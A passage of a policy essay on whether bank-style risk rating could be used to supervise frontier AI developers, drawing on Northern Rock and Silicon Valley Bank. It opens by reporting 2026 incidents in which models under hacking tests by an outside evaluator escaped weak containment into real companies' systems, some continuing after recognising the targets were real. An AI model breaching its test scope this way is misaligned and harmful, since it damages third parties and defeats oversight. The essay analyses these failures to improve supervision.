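Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular for the open connection. It also listed precautions that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them. It accepted that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, but said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is close to what a bank supervisor would expect.

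OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) attributed the case to a misconfigured test environment and promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including how they agree on a test's scope, isolate the model and report incidents.

Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from CNN. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said it was investigating. That may well be the cause, but the statement does not explain why Meta had not checked the isolation before handing over a model. A bank that blamed its data centre provider for a similar failure would have to explain to its supervisor why it had not checked the provider's set-up.

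Google's model got into three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Google in late July, but the public learned of it only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google had informed the three companies and the federal authorities. Google said it saw no need for a public announcement because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said its safety checks had worked as intended.

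| Developer | Public since | Its explanation | What it said it would do or had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 30 July | A misunderstanding, with lapses on both sides | Treat the fixes as its own responsibility and check suppliers more rigorously |
| **OpenAI** | 4 August | A misconfigured test environment | Review its terms for outside testing |
| **Meta** | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Investigate |
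| **Google** | 18 September | The model took real companies for part of the test, then acted appropriately | Inform the companies and the authorities |

Google conflates business risk and control risk in its defence. A model that stops when it realises a target is real has a good tendency, which lowers business risk. But its stopping is not evidence that containment worked, since the model was already inside a real company's systems by then. The same applies to Anthropic's cases. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, but even if its models are improving, the environment failed to contain any of the three.

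#### Irregular's account

Irregular published its own findings in August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which blames "human oversight" for the clash of names and says the problem came from a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic, however, says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the case with the shared name, or it may have been counting causes instead of incidents. A supervisor could settle the point by asking both companies for the list of affected tests.

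Irregular disabled the faulty test and said it would document each test's setup more clearly, recheck the names of fictional companies before every run, and have people review more of what models do. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them. This is a sensible precaution, though Irregular argues that some tests need a controlled connection to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

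Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that Irregular's postmortem gave no dates for the fixes, named no one responsible for them and gave no criteria outsiders could use to check them. Bank supervisors would normally ask both the bank and its supplier for all three.

Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, and all four arose in tests that the same partner had built, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic has gone further than the other developers in letting outsiders investigate. It has signed an agreement that gives METR access to staff and records, including records from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks.

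#### Why sampling would have missed the fault

The six runs Anthropic first found were about one in every 23,500. An inspector would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts chosen at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. Irregular also says the incidents were rare, and adds that logs from hacking tests are full of suspicious activity by design.

The fault was an open connection, so a supervisor would not have needed to find a break-in to identify it. Somebody could have discovered it before the tests began by trying to reach the internet from inside each environment. A developer that outsources a test should run this check itself, because it takes little time and doesn't depend on the contractor's description of the setup.

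Irregular usually had about 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. A developer with a launch date naturally wants quick results, but the deadline is part of the developer's own control risk. A supervisor could ask whether the contract leaves enough time to check the environment, and whether the evaluator has ever refused a deadline.

### One evaluator for several developers

A contractor that evaluates models for four competing developers can repeat the same mistake at all of them. Splitting the work among more evaluators would not necessarily make the public safer. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 5% chance a year of leaving a test environment open. If four developers share one evaluator, there is a 5% chance that all four are exposed. If each has its own, the chance that at least one is exposed rises to about 19%, although usually only one will be. The expected number of exposed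 developers is 0.2 a year in both cases.

A shared evaluator could therefore be the better choice if its extra income pays for better security. But it is harder to replace, and a developer that suspends it may have to choose between delaying a launch and skipping a test. Irregular had around 45 employees, so it could not easily have handed four developers' work to a separate team while it investigated.

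Concentration also meant that only Irregular was in a position to see that the same fault had affected several developers. After Anthropic contacted it on 27 July, it passed the warning on fairly quickly, telling OpenAI two days later. It was much less open with the public. In early August it declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), although it had already told Google.

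A supervisor that held every developer's register would have known within minutes which other companies to call. It could also oversee the evaluator directly, as financial authorities oversee critical suppliers. Requiring the evaluator to report incidents directly to the supervisor would be more useful still, because nobody would have to wait for four competitors to decide what to disclose.

### When the developer pays

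Developers choose and pay their evaluators, so an evaluator that embarrasses a client may lose the next contract. An evaluator with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if one left. There is no public evidence that Irregular softened a test result to keep a client, but its handling of the disclosures shows how a commercial relationship can delay information. Irregular said it had waited to publish its August account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. Elsewhere in the same post it referred to "some of the relevant parties", which is more accurate because Google had not yet commented.

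The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is a partial comparison. It had its own incident in July, when models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of a hacking test. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access but had not explained how they could use it. According to OpenAI, AISI began the test on 25 July, detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. AISI identified 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The Record notes that AISI's public report named the models, gave the number and times of the incidents, and committed the institute to an independent review.

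Public funding did not prevent the mistake, and AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, but the funding did remove one reason to keep quiet afterwards. One case on each side is very little evidence, and a government body may have other reasons for silence, such as national security.

British financial regulators can order a bank to pay for a review by an outside expert, and can appoint the expert themselves. A supervisor of AI developers could do the same for the most important tests, so that the developer pays but has less influence over the evaluator. The supervisor would still have to check the evaluator's security separately, since even an impartial evaluator can leave a network connection open.

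Some American politicians also want fixed rules. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. A disclosure rule would have mattered most in Google's case, where the company itself decided that the public did not need to know.

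### Developers as suppliers to banks

Banks buy AI from other companies, so financial supervisors might also oversee AI developers as critical suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Not all of this AI comes from frontier developers, but a serious fault in a popular model could affect many banks at once.

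#### What the authorities said in 2026

The authorities' statements in 2026 were mostly about a different danger, that criminals would use AI to attack banks. In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned that frontier models could already outperform skilled practitioners and make cyber attacks worse. A&O Shearman's *BoE, FCA and HMT joint statement on AI frontier models* (2026) lists what they asked financial firms to do, including managing AI-related cyber risks from suppliers and open-source software.

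On 7 July, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial stability, warned that financial oversight should address the risks of frontier AI. It also called on the EU to build up its own expertise and "strategic autonomy" (Roux, 2026, *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns*). The Board was concerned partly because it thought AI had cut the time attackers need to turn a software flaw into a working attack from days or weeks to minutes or hours.

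The three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, followed with a joint statement that relied on DORA and the EU's AI Act and created no new rules, according to XBRL International's *Europe's supervisors turn attention to frontier AI* (2026). They wanted firms to keep a full inventory of their technology, including AI components, and to map how the parts depend on one another. Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI* adds that the authorities had begun asking some of the critical suppliers designated under DORA how they manage frontier AI risks. The European Central Bank separately gave the largest banks until the end of October to submit plans for dealing with AI-related cyber attacks, and told them to check whether their supplier management was still good enough.

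#### Whether any developer has been designated

The UK has not designated any company for its work as an AI developer. In November 2026 the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine. The EU's original list of 19, published in November 2025, included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

Google comes closest, because both lists include its cloud business and its corporate group also develops Gemini. But UK oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. That oversight would not extend to a hacking test of an unreleased model.

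This could change. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. After the first four designations, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

#### What designation could achieve

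Designating a developer would let a public authority demand information from it and require it to report serious disruptions. Governments could designate developers under existing law, without waiting for a new agency. Financial regulators also have long experience inspecting technology suppliers.

However, their objective would be financial stability, so they would look mainly at whether the service keeps running. A model that runs reliably can still help someone build a weapon. Much of the danger also comes from models that no bank has bought, including those that developers use only internally. Even the cyber threat that most worried the authorities would fall largely outside the regime, because criminals can attack a bank with a model from any developer.

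The goals of containing dangerous models and keeping the financial system stable could also conflict. A supervisor who discovers that a model is dangerous may want the developer to withdraw it within the hour, while a financial regulator may fear that this would stop payments at a dozen banks. Exit plans could reduce that conflict. If each bank had tested switching to another model or to human staff, a developer could shut down a dangerous system without causing a financial emergency, and would have one less excuse for keeping it running.

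## What the record of bank supervision shows

Bank supervisors have rated firms in this way for over twenty years, and some of the firms they rated well have failed. After Northern Rock failed in Britain and Silicon Valley Bank failed in California, the supervisors published unusually frank accounts of their own work. The two accounts include examples of supervisors misjudging the business, misjudging the controls, and rating a firm correctly but doing too little in response.

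### Northern Rock

Most banks fund their loans mainly with customers' deposits, but Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle, relied heavily on money borrowed from other financial institutions and investors, which it had to keep renewing. In August 2007 that funding dried up. In September its customers queued to take out their savings, in what the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* describes as the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The committee of MPs mostly blamed the directors for their "reckless business model", but it also criticised the FSA for systematic failures.

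The FSA had classed Northern Rock as a high-impact firm, so its supervisors should have had a "close and continuous" relationship with the bank. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that the FSA's internal auditors found only eight such meetings between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each between January and 9 August 2007.

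The FSA had last fully assessed Northern Rock in February 2006. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, a review panel decided that the bank merited the lightest regime and extended the time until its next assessment from two years to three. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that the FSA's internal auditors could not fully establish what had happened leading up to the February 2006 assessment. Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, which sets out the problems a firm must fix.

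The panel had little chance of noticing its mistake. The FSA did not require supervisors to give these panels developed financial analysis, so members could not see how much more Northern Rock depended on wholesale funding than its competitors did. Until June 2006, the bank's supervisors belonged to a department that mainly oversaw insurers. The team that took over supervised only one other major firm, an insurance group. Northern Rock was not grouped with the other deposit-taking banks until February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it in two and a half years.

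The supervisors' main error concerned business risk, because the hazard was the bank's funding model. According to Moore, the auditors criticised the supervisors for not following up rigorously with the bank's managers when changing markets made its business model vulnerable. The supervisors do not seem to have tested the bank's controls much either. In *The FSA's Supervisory Enhancement Programme*, the Financial Services Authority accepts that it did not challenge the board rigorously enough on its risk management or its understanding of the bank's business model.

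Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, later told MPs that the three-year interval was inadequate, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*. But a two-year interval would have put the next assessment in February 2008, five months after the run. A shorter timetable would not have been enough on its own, because the supervisors needed to reassess the bank when its funding market changed.

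The FSA argued that better supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. This may be true of the last few weeks, when nobody could have replaced the lost funding quickly. The argument is less convincing for 2006, when supervisors could still have pressed the bank to borrow for longer periods or hold more cash.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. Uninsured depositors had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

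SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5% a year and new bonds start to pay 4.5%, the old one is worth only about $76 for each $100 of face value. A bank that says it will hold a bond until it matures can leave this loss out of its reported capital, but it must report the loss if it has to sell. SVB held $98 billion of such bonds in 2021 and had $15.5 billion of capital at the end of 2022. A fall of about 16% in the bonds' value would have equalled that capital.

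On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March and another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's banking department closed the bank. Together these requests came to about 86% of the bank's deposits.

#### What the supervisors had rated

The Federal Reserve and the California department supervised SVB jointly and rated it on the CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 5. From 2017 to 2021 they gave the bank a 1 for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, and a 2 in every other category. In August 2022 they lowered its management and overall ratings to 3 and its liquidity rating to 2. SVB still had these ratings when it failed, although a bank with an overall rating of 3 is by definition unlikely to fail.

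The Federal Reserve issued 54 findings to SVB's parent company from 2019 onwards, each telling it to fix a weakness. When the bank failed, 31 were still open, triple the average at similar banks according to the trade body CCUL. Thirteen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or information security. Only one concerned interest rate risk, and supervisors had opened it less than four months before the failure. Six concerned liquidity, and these came from an examination of how the bank managed its liquidity, separately from how much it had.

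A separate surveillance team at the Fed, which compared data across banks, identified SVB as having some of the largest unrealised losses, and by June 2022 the parent company was on a watchlist. The examiners responsible for SVB proposed an in-depth review of its interest rate risk but gave priority to serious problems in governance and internal audit. They eventually scheduled the review for May 2023, but the bank failed in March. One Fed official told the inspector general that the examiners were highlighting weak risk management while more serious problems were emerging.

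#### Why they acted slowly

SVB's parent company moved to the Fed's programme for large banks in 2021, after its assets passed $100 billion. That autumn the new supervisory team considered rating the company's governance and controls as deficient. The team and senior officials held back because the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier, and they thought they needed more evidence to overturn that rating. They issued the downgrade in August 2022.

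A deficient rating normally leads to a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank promises to fix its problems. Staff from several agencies had to review the memorandum for this bank, and they considered waiting for the results of further examinations. It was still a draft when the bank failed, nearly seven months after the downgrade.

In the cover letter to its review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" but admitted that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021, supervisors dropped a planned agreement about SVB's technology because they thought policymakers would not support it. The Fed's supervisory headcount also fell by 3% between 2016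 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

The review also partly blamed a 2018 law that loosened rules for medium-sized banks. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes this and points to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises. Those rises explain why the bonds lost value, but not why supervisors who knew that rates were rising put off the review of interest rate risk.

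The two cases compare as follows:

| Case | Business risk | Control risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Northern Rock, 2005–07** | Misjudged, because supervisors underrated the funding model | Barely tested | Very little, since the rating called for little |
| **SVB, 2017 to mid-2021** | Misjudged, with liquidity rated "strong" | Misjudged, with management rated "satisfactory" | Routine findings |
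| **SVB, late 2021 to 2023** | Still misjudged | Largely right | Too slow |

### Good ratings and less scrutiny

In both cases a good rating reduced the scrutiny that might have corrected it. The FSA's panel judged Northern Rock to be safe and postponed its next assessment. The Fed used a statistical model to shift examiners' time away from low-risk banks, and the hours it spent on SVB fell between 2017 and 2019 while the bank grew quickly. When the pandemic forced the Fed to choose which examinations to keep, it ranked SVB as low risk because technology companies seemed less exposed than hotels or restaurants, and then cancelled five of the bank's examinations.

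Suppose supervisors have wrongly rated a firm as safe, and each full examination has a 50% chance of revealing the mistake. With one examination a year, they have about an 88% chance of discovering it within three years. If the good rating leads them to examine the firm only once in that time, the chance falls to 50%. A supervisor can limit this problem by examining a few well-rated firms at random each year and by treating very fast growth as a reason to reassess a firm from scratch. The inspector general similarly recommended that the Fed adapt its approach to banks with rapid growth or unusual business models.

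The Fed's quality checks did not catch the error. Staff in Washington rate the regional Reserve Banks on their supervision. In 2022 they rated San Francisco's large-bank programme "strong" and said the team responsible for SVB had shown superior ability.

### Black's two warnings

Black had warned in 2004, before either failure, that risk-based supervisors might concentrate more on finding problems than on fixing them. SVB's supervisors, for example, had correctly identified serious weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit by May 2022, but ten months later they still had no enforcement agreement in place.

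OSFI had tried to avoid this by reforming how it intervened before reforming how it assessed risk. It published its stages of intervention in 1997, two years before it introduced its method for rating inherent risk and controls. A senior official told Black that staff used to analyse an institution and then watch and worry, but that the stages moved them "from analysis to action". OSFI also pointed to high recovery rates when institutions were wound up, including a full recovery for policyholders of the insurer Confederation Life. That case is weak evidence for the reform, because the liquidation had begun two years before OSFI introduced the stages.

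Black also warned that risk-based supervision reduces the danger of relying too much on firms' own controls but does not remove it. SVB's supervisors drew on its internal audit and risk staff in their routine monitoring, yet in late 2022 they judged internal audit not fully effective. They also concluded that the bank's simulations of interest rate risk were unreliable and had given it a false sense of safety. Some of the information behind the earlier good ratings was therefore probably poor.

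After Northern Rock failed, the Financial Services Authority repeated that a firm's board and managers are primarily responsible for the firm. This assigns blame fairly, but a supervisor can't use it to judge how far to believe them.

### Evidence from larger numbers of banks

Two failures cannot show whether supervision usually works, because a bank that supervisors keep from failing rarely gets a public review. Economists have tried to find out by comparing many banks, but supervisors spend more time on risky banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision appear to cause risk.

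In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared banks across the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. They found that supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each district, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank among the five largest in its district can therefore get more of the supervisors' time than a very similar bank in a district with more big banks, for a reason that has little to do with how risky it is.

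The researchers matched such banks and found that those with more supervision held safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or make lower profits. This is encouraging, though the matched banks could still have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The study also looked at how much attention banks received, so it does not show that the ratings were accurate or that closer supervision prevents very rare disasters.

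*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared state and federal supervisors' ratings of the same banks to test their consistency. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-licensed American banks, on a timetable fixed in advance and using the same CAMELS scale. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors.

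Where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government assistance. The study linked this leniency to the weight state supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

A rating therefore depends partly on who gives it. If one agency would downgrade a firm in 20% of examinations and another in only 10%, the firm may keep its rating only because the more lenient agency examined it. Ratings are still useful, but a supervisor should have a second team rate some of the same firms independently and investigate any differences.

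### Capture

Capture can be material or cultural. In material capture, supervisors go easy on a firm because they want something from it, such as a well-paid job. In cultural capture, supervisors spend so much time with the firm's managers that they come to see things as the managers do. Cultural capture is harder to detect because the supervisors may believe they are being fair.

Discretion makes both kinds worse. When a supervisor decides that a weakness is tolerable, the written decision could look the same whether it reflects good judgement or favouritism, whereas an inspector who ignores a broken rule leaves a visible gap. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge. The Fed normally keeps its ratings and letters confidential, and it published those in *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* only because it regarded the bank's failure as exceptional. Secrecy is justified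 in banking because news of a bad rating could start a run.

SVB's chief executive had an apparent conflict of interest because he sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of SVB's supervisors. The Fed's rules barred him from supervisory matters, and the inspector general found no sign in interviews that he had influenced them. After discussing the downgrade, officials considered removing him from the board but decided against it, partly because his departure might have revealed SVB's confidential rating.

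Supervisory staff described pressure from policymakers rather than from SVB, so capture by the bank does not seem to be the main explanation for the slow response. Woods argues that supervisors should reach their conclusions independently of both the firm and political considerations, and that colleagues should challenge those conclusions.

#### Whether the remedies work

Wills lists several remedies for capture. The evidence for them is uneven, and some of it comes from these two failures.

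**Rotation** moves supervisors between firms before they become too close to one. SVB's new supervisory team recognised within months that the bank's governance was weaker than the previous team had thought, which suggests that rotation helps. But the new team was also reluctant to contradict a recent rating, and it was not fully staffed until August 2022. At Northern Rock, responsibility for the bank changed departments so often that no supervisor knew it well. A supervisory agency could reduce these problems by overlapping the old and new teams, and by letting the new team rate the firm without justifying every change from the old rating.

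**Cooling-off periods** stop supervisors from moving straight to the firms they oversaw. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year. The case for such a rule is reasonable, but Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that it would not have removed the leniency they found. A long ban could also discourage experts from becoming supervisors.

**Cross-firm reviews** compare several firms on the same subject, so a team used to one firm's habits can see that they are unusual. The record supports using these reviews to find problems. The Fed's surveillance team noticed SVB's losses by comparing banks, and a comparison of funding models could have shown Northern Rock's panel what it was missing. But the SVB examiners did not act on the warning in time. Supervisors should have to answer such warnings in writing by a set date.

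With **overlapping agencies**, a firm has to win over more than one supervisor. The strongest evidence that this helps comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that federal examiners often downgraded banks that state examiners had treated more gently. The drawback is that overlap can delay enforcement. SVB had two supervisors, and when it failed, its enforcement agreement was about to go back to the California department for another round of review. Each agency should therefore be able to act alone in an emergency.

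### The American turn towards financial risk

Since 2025, American bank supervisors have been shifting their focus from banks' processes to risks that could materially damage banks' finances. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to limit formal findings mainly to problems that could cause material financial harm, along with actual breaches of the law. The Federal Reserve told its examiners to prioritize material financial risks and not to spend too much time on procedures and documents. It also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

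The Fed also adopted a change to its ratings of large banking groups in November 2025. It rates these groups on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Previously, a group lost its "well managed" status, and with it some freedom to expand, if any of the three ratings was deficient. Under the change, a group can keep that status with one rating at the milder of the two deficient levels.

#### The case for the change

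Much of the case for the change rests on SVB. Its examiners issued many findings about committees, audits and computer access while the bank's bonds lost value. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting". The witness thought tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough, and that examiners should concentrate on core financial risks. The Federal Reserve OIG likewise concluded that the large-bank examiners had paid too much attention to risk management and too little to the bank's financial condition.

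Long lists of findings can also make it harder for a board to see what matters. A bank with 31 open findings may spend its time on the ones that are easiest to close. If supervisors issued fewer findings and linked each to a serious danger, managers would have less excuse for overlooking those dangers.

#### The case against it

However, the inspector general asked for balance and did not tell the Fed to stop examining controls. Of SVB's weaknesses, supervisors judged poor governance most accurately, and they identified it well before the run. OSFI had rejected automatic financial triggers so that its supervisors could act on such early signs.

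A requirement to show material harm could also slow supervisors down. SVB's examiners delayed a downgrade because they thought they needed more evidence, and a higher standard would probably have made them wait longer. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review of SVB and was still a Fed governor in 2025, opposed the change to the ratings.

In August 2022, seven months before SVB collapsed, its parent company had the top rating for capital, a passing rating for liquidity and the milder deficient rating for governance and controls. Under the new rule, it would have kept its "well managed" status. The rule depends on examiners getting the financial ratings right, and they got SVB's liquidity rating wrong. Supporters of the change could fairly reply that examiners would have rated liquidity lower if they had concentrated on financial risk, and that may be true.

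#### What it means for ratings of controls

The case for the change is strongest where control ratings are no longer tied to a hazard. A bank can have well-kept minutes and a well-staffed audit department while one bad bet threatens to ruin it. Supervisors should therefore assess the business risk first and state which danger each control finding relates to. Under that approach, SVB's weak interest rate simulations would have ranked far above most of its technology findings, because they directly concerned the loss that could destroy the bank.

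Giving controls much less weight is easier to defend in banking than at an AI developer. A bank examiner who spends less time on procedures can still see much of the danger directly in bond prices and deposit figures. A developer has no equivalent figures for what its models might do, and tests of those models can mislead. OSFI's doubts about letting non-financial weaknesses determine a bank's rating also concerned a different kind of failure. A weak control over a dangerous model may not affect the developer's finances until the model harms somebody else, so a supervisor who waited for material financial damage would often be too late.

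## Whether the framework can be adapted to AI developers

A government that wanted to rate AI developers as bank supervisors rate banks would first have to supervise them, and supervision needs its own justification. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* sets a strict test. Governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Meeting that test would not yet justify a score, since officials can read documents, question staff and order changes without rating anything. The case for adapting the financial framework therefore needs four premises:

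1. Rules, audits, licences and liability cannot control the dangers of frontier AI well enough without supervision.
2. Those dangers are serious enough to justify the risks of official discretion.
3. Supervisors could get the information, skill and authority they need.
4. They would make better decisions if they rated business risk and control risk separately.

### Testing the premises

Finance and nuclear power have the most intensive kind of supervision, in which officials follow individual companies continuously. This is useful because companies find ways around predictable rules, outsiders struggle to understand the companies, and safety can deteriorate quickly between inspections. The cost is justified because accidents are extremely expensive and there are few large companies to watch. Frontier AI seems to share all five features.

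Gaming, complexity and speed all support the premise that other approaches to supervision fall short. A threshold of 10^26 training operations would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, yet New York and Illinois have since written that threshold into law. In 2026, OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand what their agents were doing, so an inspector who visited once a year with a checklist would have had little chance of understanding it.

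But the events of 2026 also count partly against the premise. A rule requiring someone to try to reach the internet from inside every test environment would probably have exposed the open connections in Irregular's tests, and inspectors could enforce it without using discretion. Also, no one has tried strict rules, compulsory audits and heavy liability together. The premise is wrong for some familiar dangers, but it seems right for dangers that nobody has anticipated, because a legislature cannot write a rule about them.

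**Whether the stakes are high enough.** New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines catastrophic risk to include single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do over $1 billion of damage, as quoted in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Wills concedes that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. He would have supervisors start by collecting information and spreading good practice between developers, and delay launches or revoke licences only if they found serious risks.

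How much discretion this justifies depends on the power. Suppose an order to delay a launch costs the developer and its customers $2 billion, and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion. The order is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points, and experts disagree about whether the chance is that high in the first place. Reading a developer's internal risk assessments costs far less, so the premise is much easier to accept for powers to gather information. A government could also use a power to stop launches to punish a company whose politics it disliked, so officials should have to give written reasons and developers should be able to appeal quickly.

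**Whether supervision could succeed.** Wills would give supervisors their authority through a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. A government could also afford the staff, because there are few companies to supervise. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank groups. At that rate, five developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors and ten would need 150 to 200.

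It would be harder to make sure that supervisors saw what mattered, because they could not read everything and would depend on the developer to select and summarise. A developer would have a reason to cooperate, since it could expect much closer inspection if caught hiding something, but only if its own managers knew about the problem. The number of companies may also grow as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. This premise is therefore plausible for the leading developers now and less so for those that catch up.

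Officials who write down a rating commit to a view before anything goes wrong, and a second team can check it. Rating business risks and control risks separately also stops a good safety record from hiding a growing hazard. But Northern Rock and Silicon Valley Bank show that a wrong rating can be worse than none if it leads supervisors to look elsewhere. The case for scoring developers is weaker than the case for supervising them, and scoring faces four serious objections.

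### Too few firms to rank

One of the framework's main purposes is to help supervisors decide which firms to examine. A supervisor with five or ten developers can examine them all, so it would need the framework only to rank the issues within each company.

That is still useful, because a team of 20 cannot examine everything a large developer does. Suppose the team has forty things to examine and time for ten thorough examinations a year. Hacking tests with the safeguards off would come near the top, because the business risk is high and the containment may be untested. Gaps in the records of a staff training course would come near the bottom, even though they would be much easier to write up.

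Even if the supervisor ranks issues, it could not check the scores against later failures with only five developers and, hopefully, no catastrophes. The scores would remain informed opinions, and the supervisor should present them as such.

### The whole sector may be too dangerous

Bank supervisors can usually assume that banking as a whole is tolerable and look for the banks that stand out. Some people at AI companies do not believe their own industry is tolerable. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on stress-testing alignment, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

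Hubinger's figure of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year if spread evenly. One official estimated that APRA commonly intervened in a large institution at a 3% risk of failure over five years, or about 0.6% a year. Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement and nobody can verify it, but if it is even roughly right, knowing that a developer was no worse than its competitors would not be very reassuring.

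An absolute scale for business risk answers part of this objection, but the supervisor would still need a way to respond if every developer received the worst rating. Bank supervisors often urge a failing firm to find a healthy buyer, which would achieve nothing if the buyer's models were just as dangerous. A supervisor of AI developers would need the power to restrict an activity at every developer at once, and a legislature would have to decide what level of risk triggers that power.

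That power could also help because each company is reluctant to stop while its rivals continue, a problem the companies say they cannot solve themselves. A supervisor could stop all the developers in its jurisdiction on the same day. It could not stop those abroad, so dangerous work could still move elsewhere.

### No agreed measure of safety

AI developers have no generally accepted equivalent of the core damage frequency that nuclear engineers estimate or the capital ratio that banks calculate, and their tests can mislead. Supporters of supervision reply that this makes discretion more valuable, because officials can act on evidence that nobody knows how to turn into a rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that regulators can judge whether a developer's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. It suggests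 that, before deploying a system, developers might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

Reviewing safety cases works better for supervision than for scoring. An official who finds a gap in a safety case has learned something definite, but turning that finding into a score of 3 out of 4 adds little unless other officials would also give it a 3. A supervisor should therefore use a few broad grades with written reasons, and publish how often a second team's grades differ from the first team's.

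Some useful indicators do not require agreement on what safety is. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. If a developer finishes a model every four months and one outside team reviews them one at a time, taking six months for each, then after two years the developer will have built six models and the team will have reviewed three. The paper uses the term "review debt" for important questions about one generation that remain unassessed when the developer trains or deploys the next.

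A supervisor could count growing review debt as a control risk, because it means the developer is building faster than anyone can check. The paper acknowledges that comparing building time with review time has limits. A longer review is not necessarily a better one, and a developer could make its building time look longer or shorter by choosing when to start counting.

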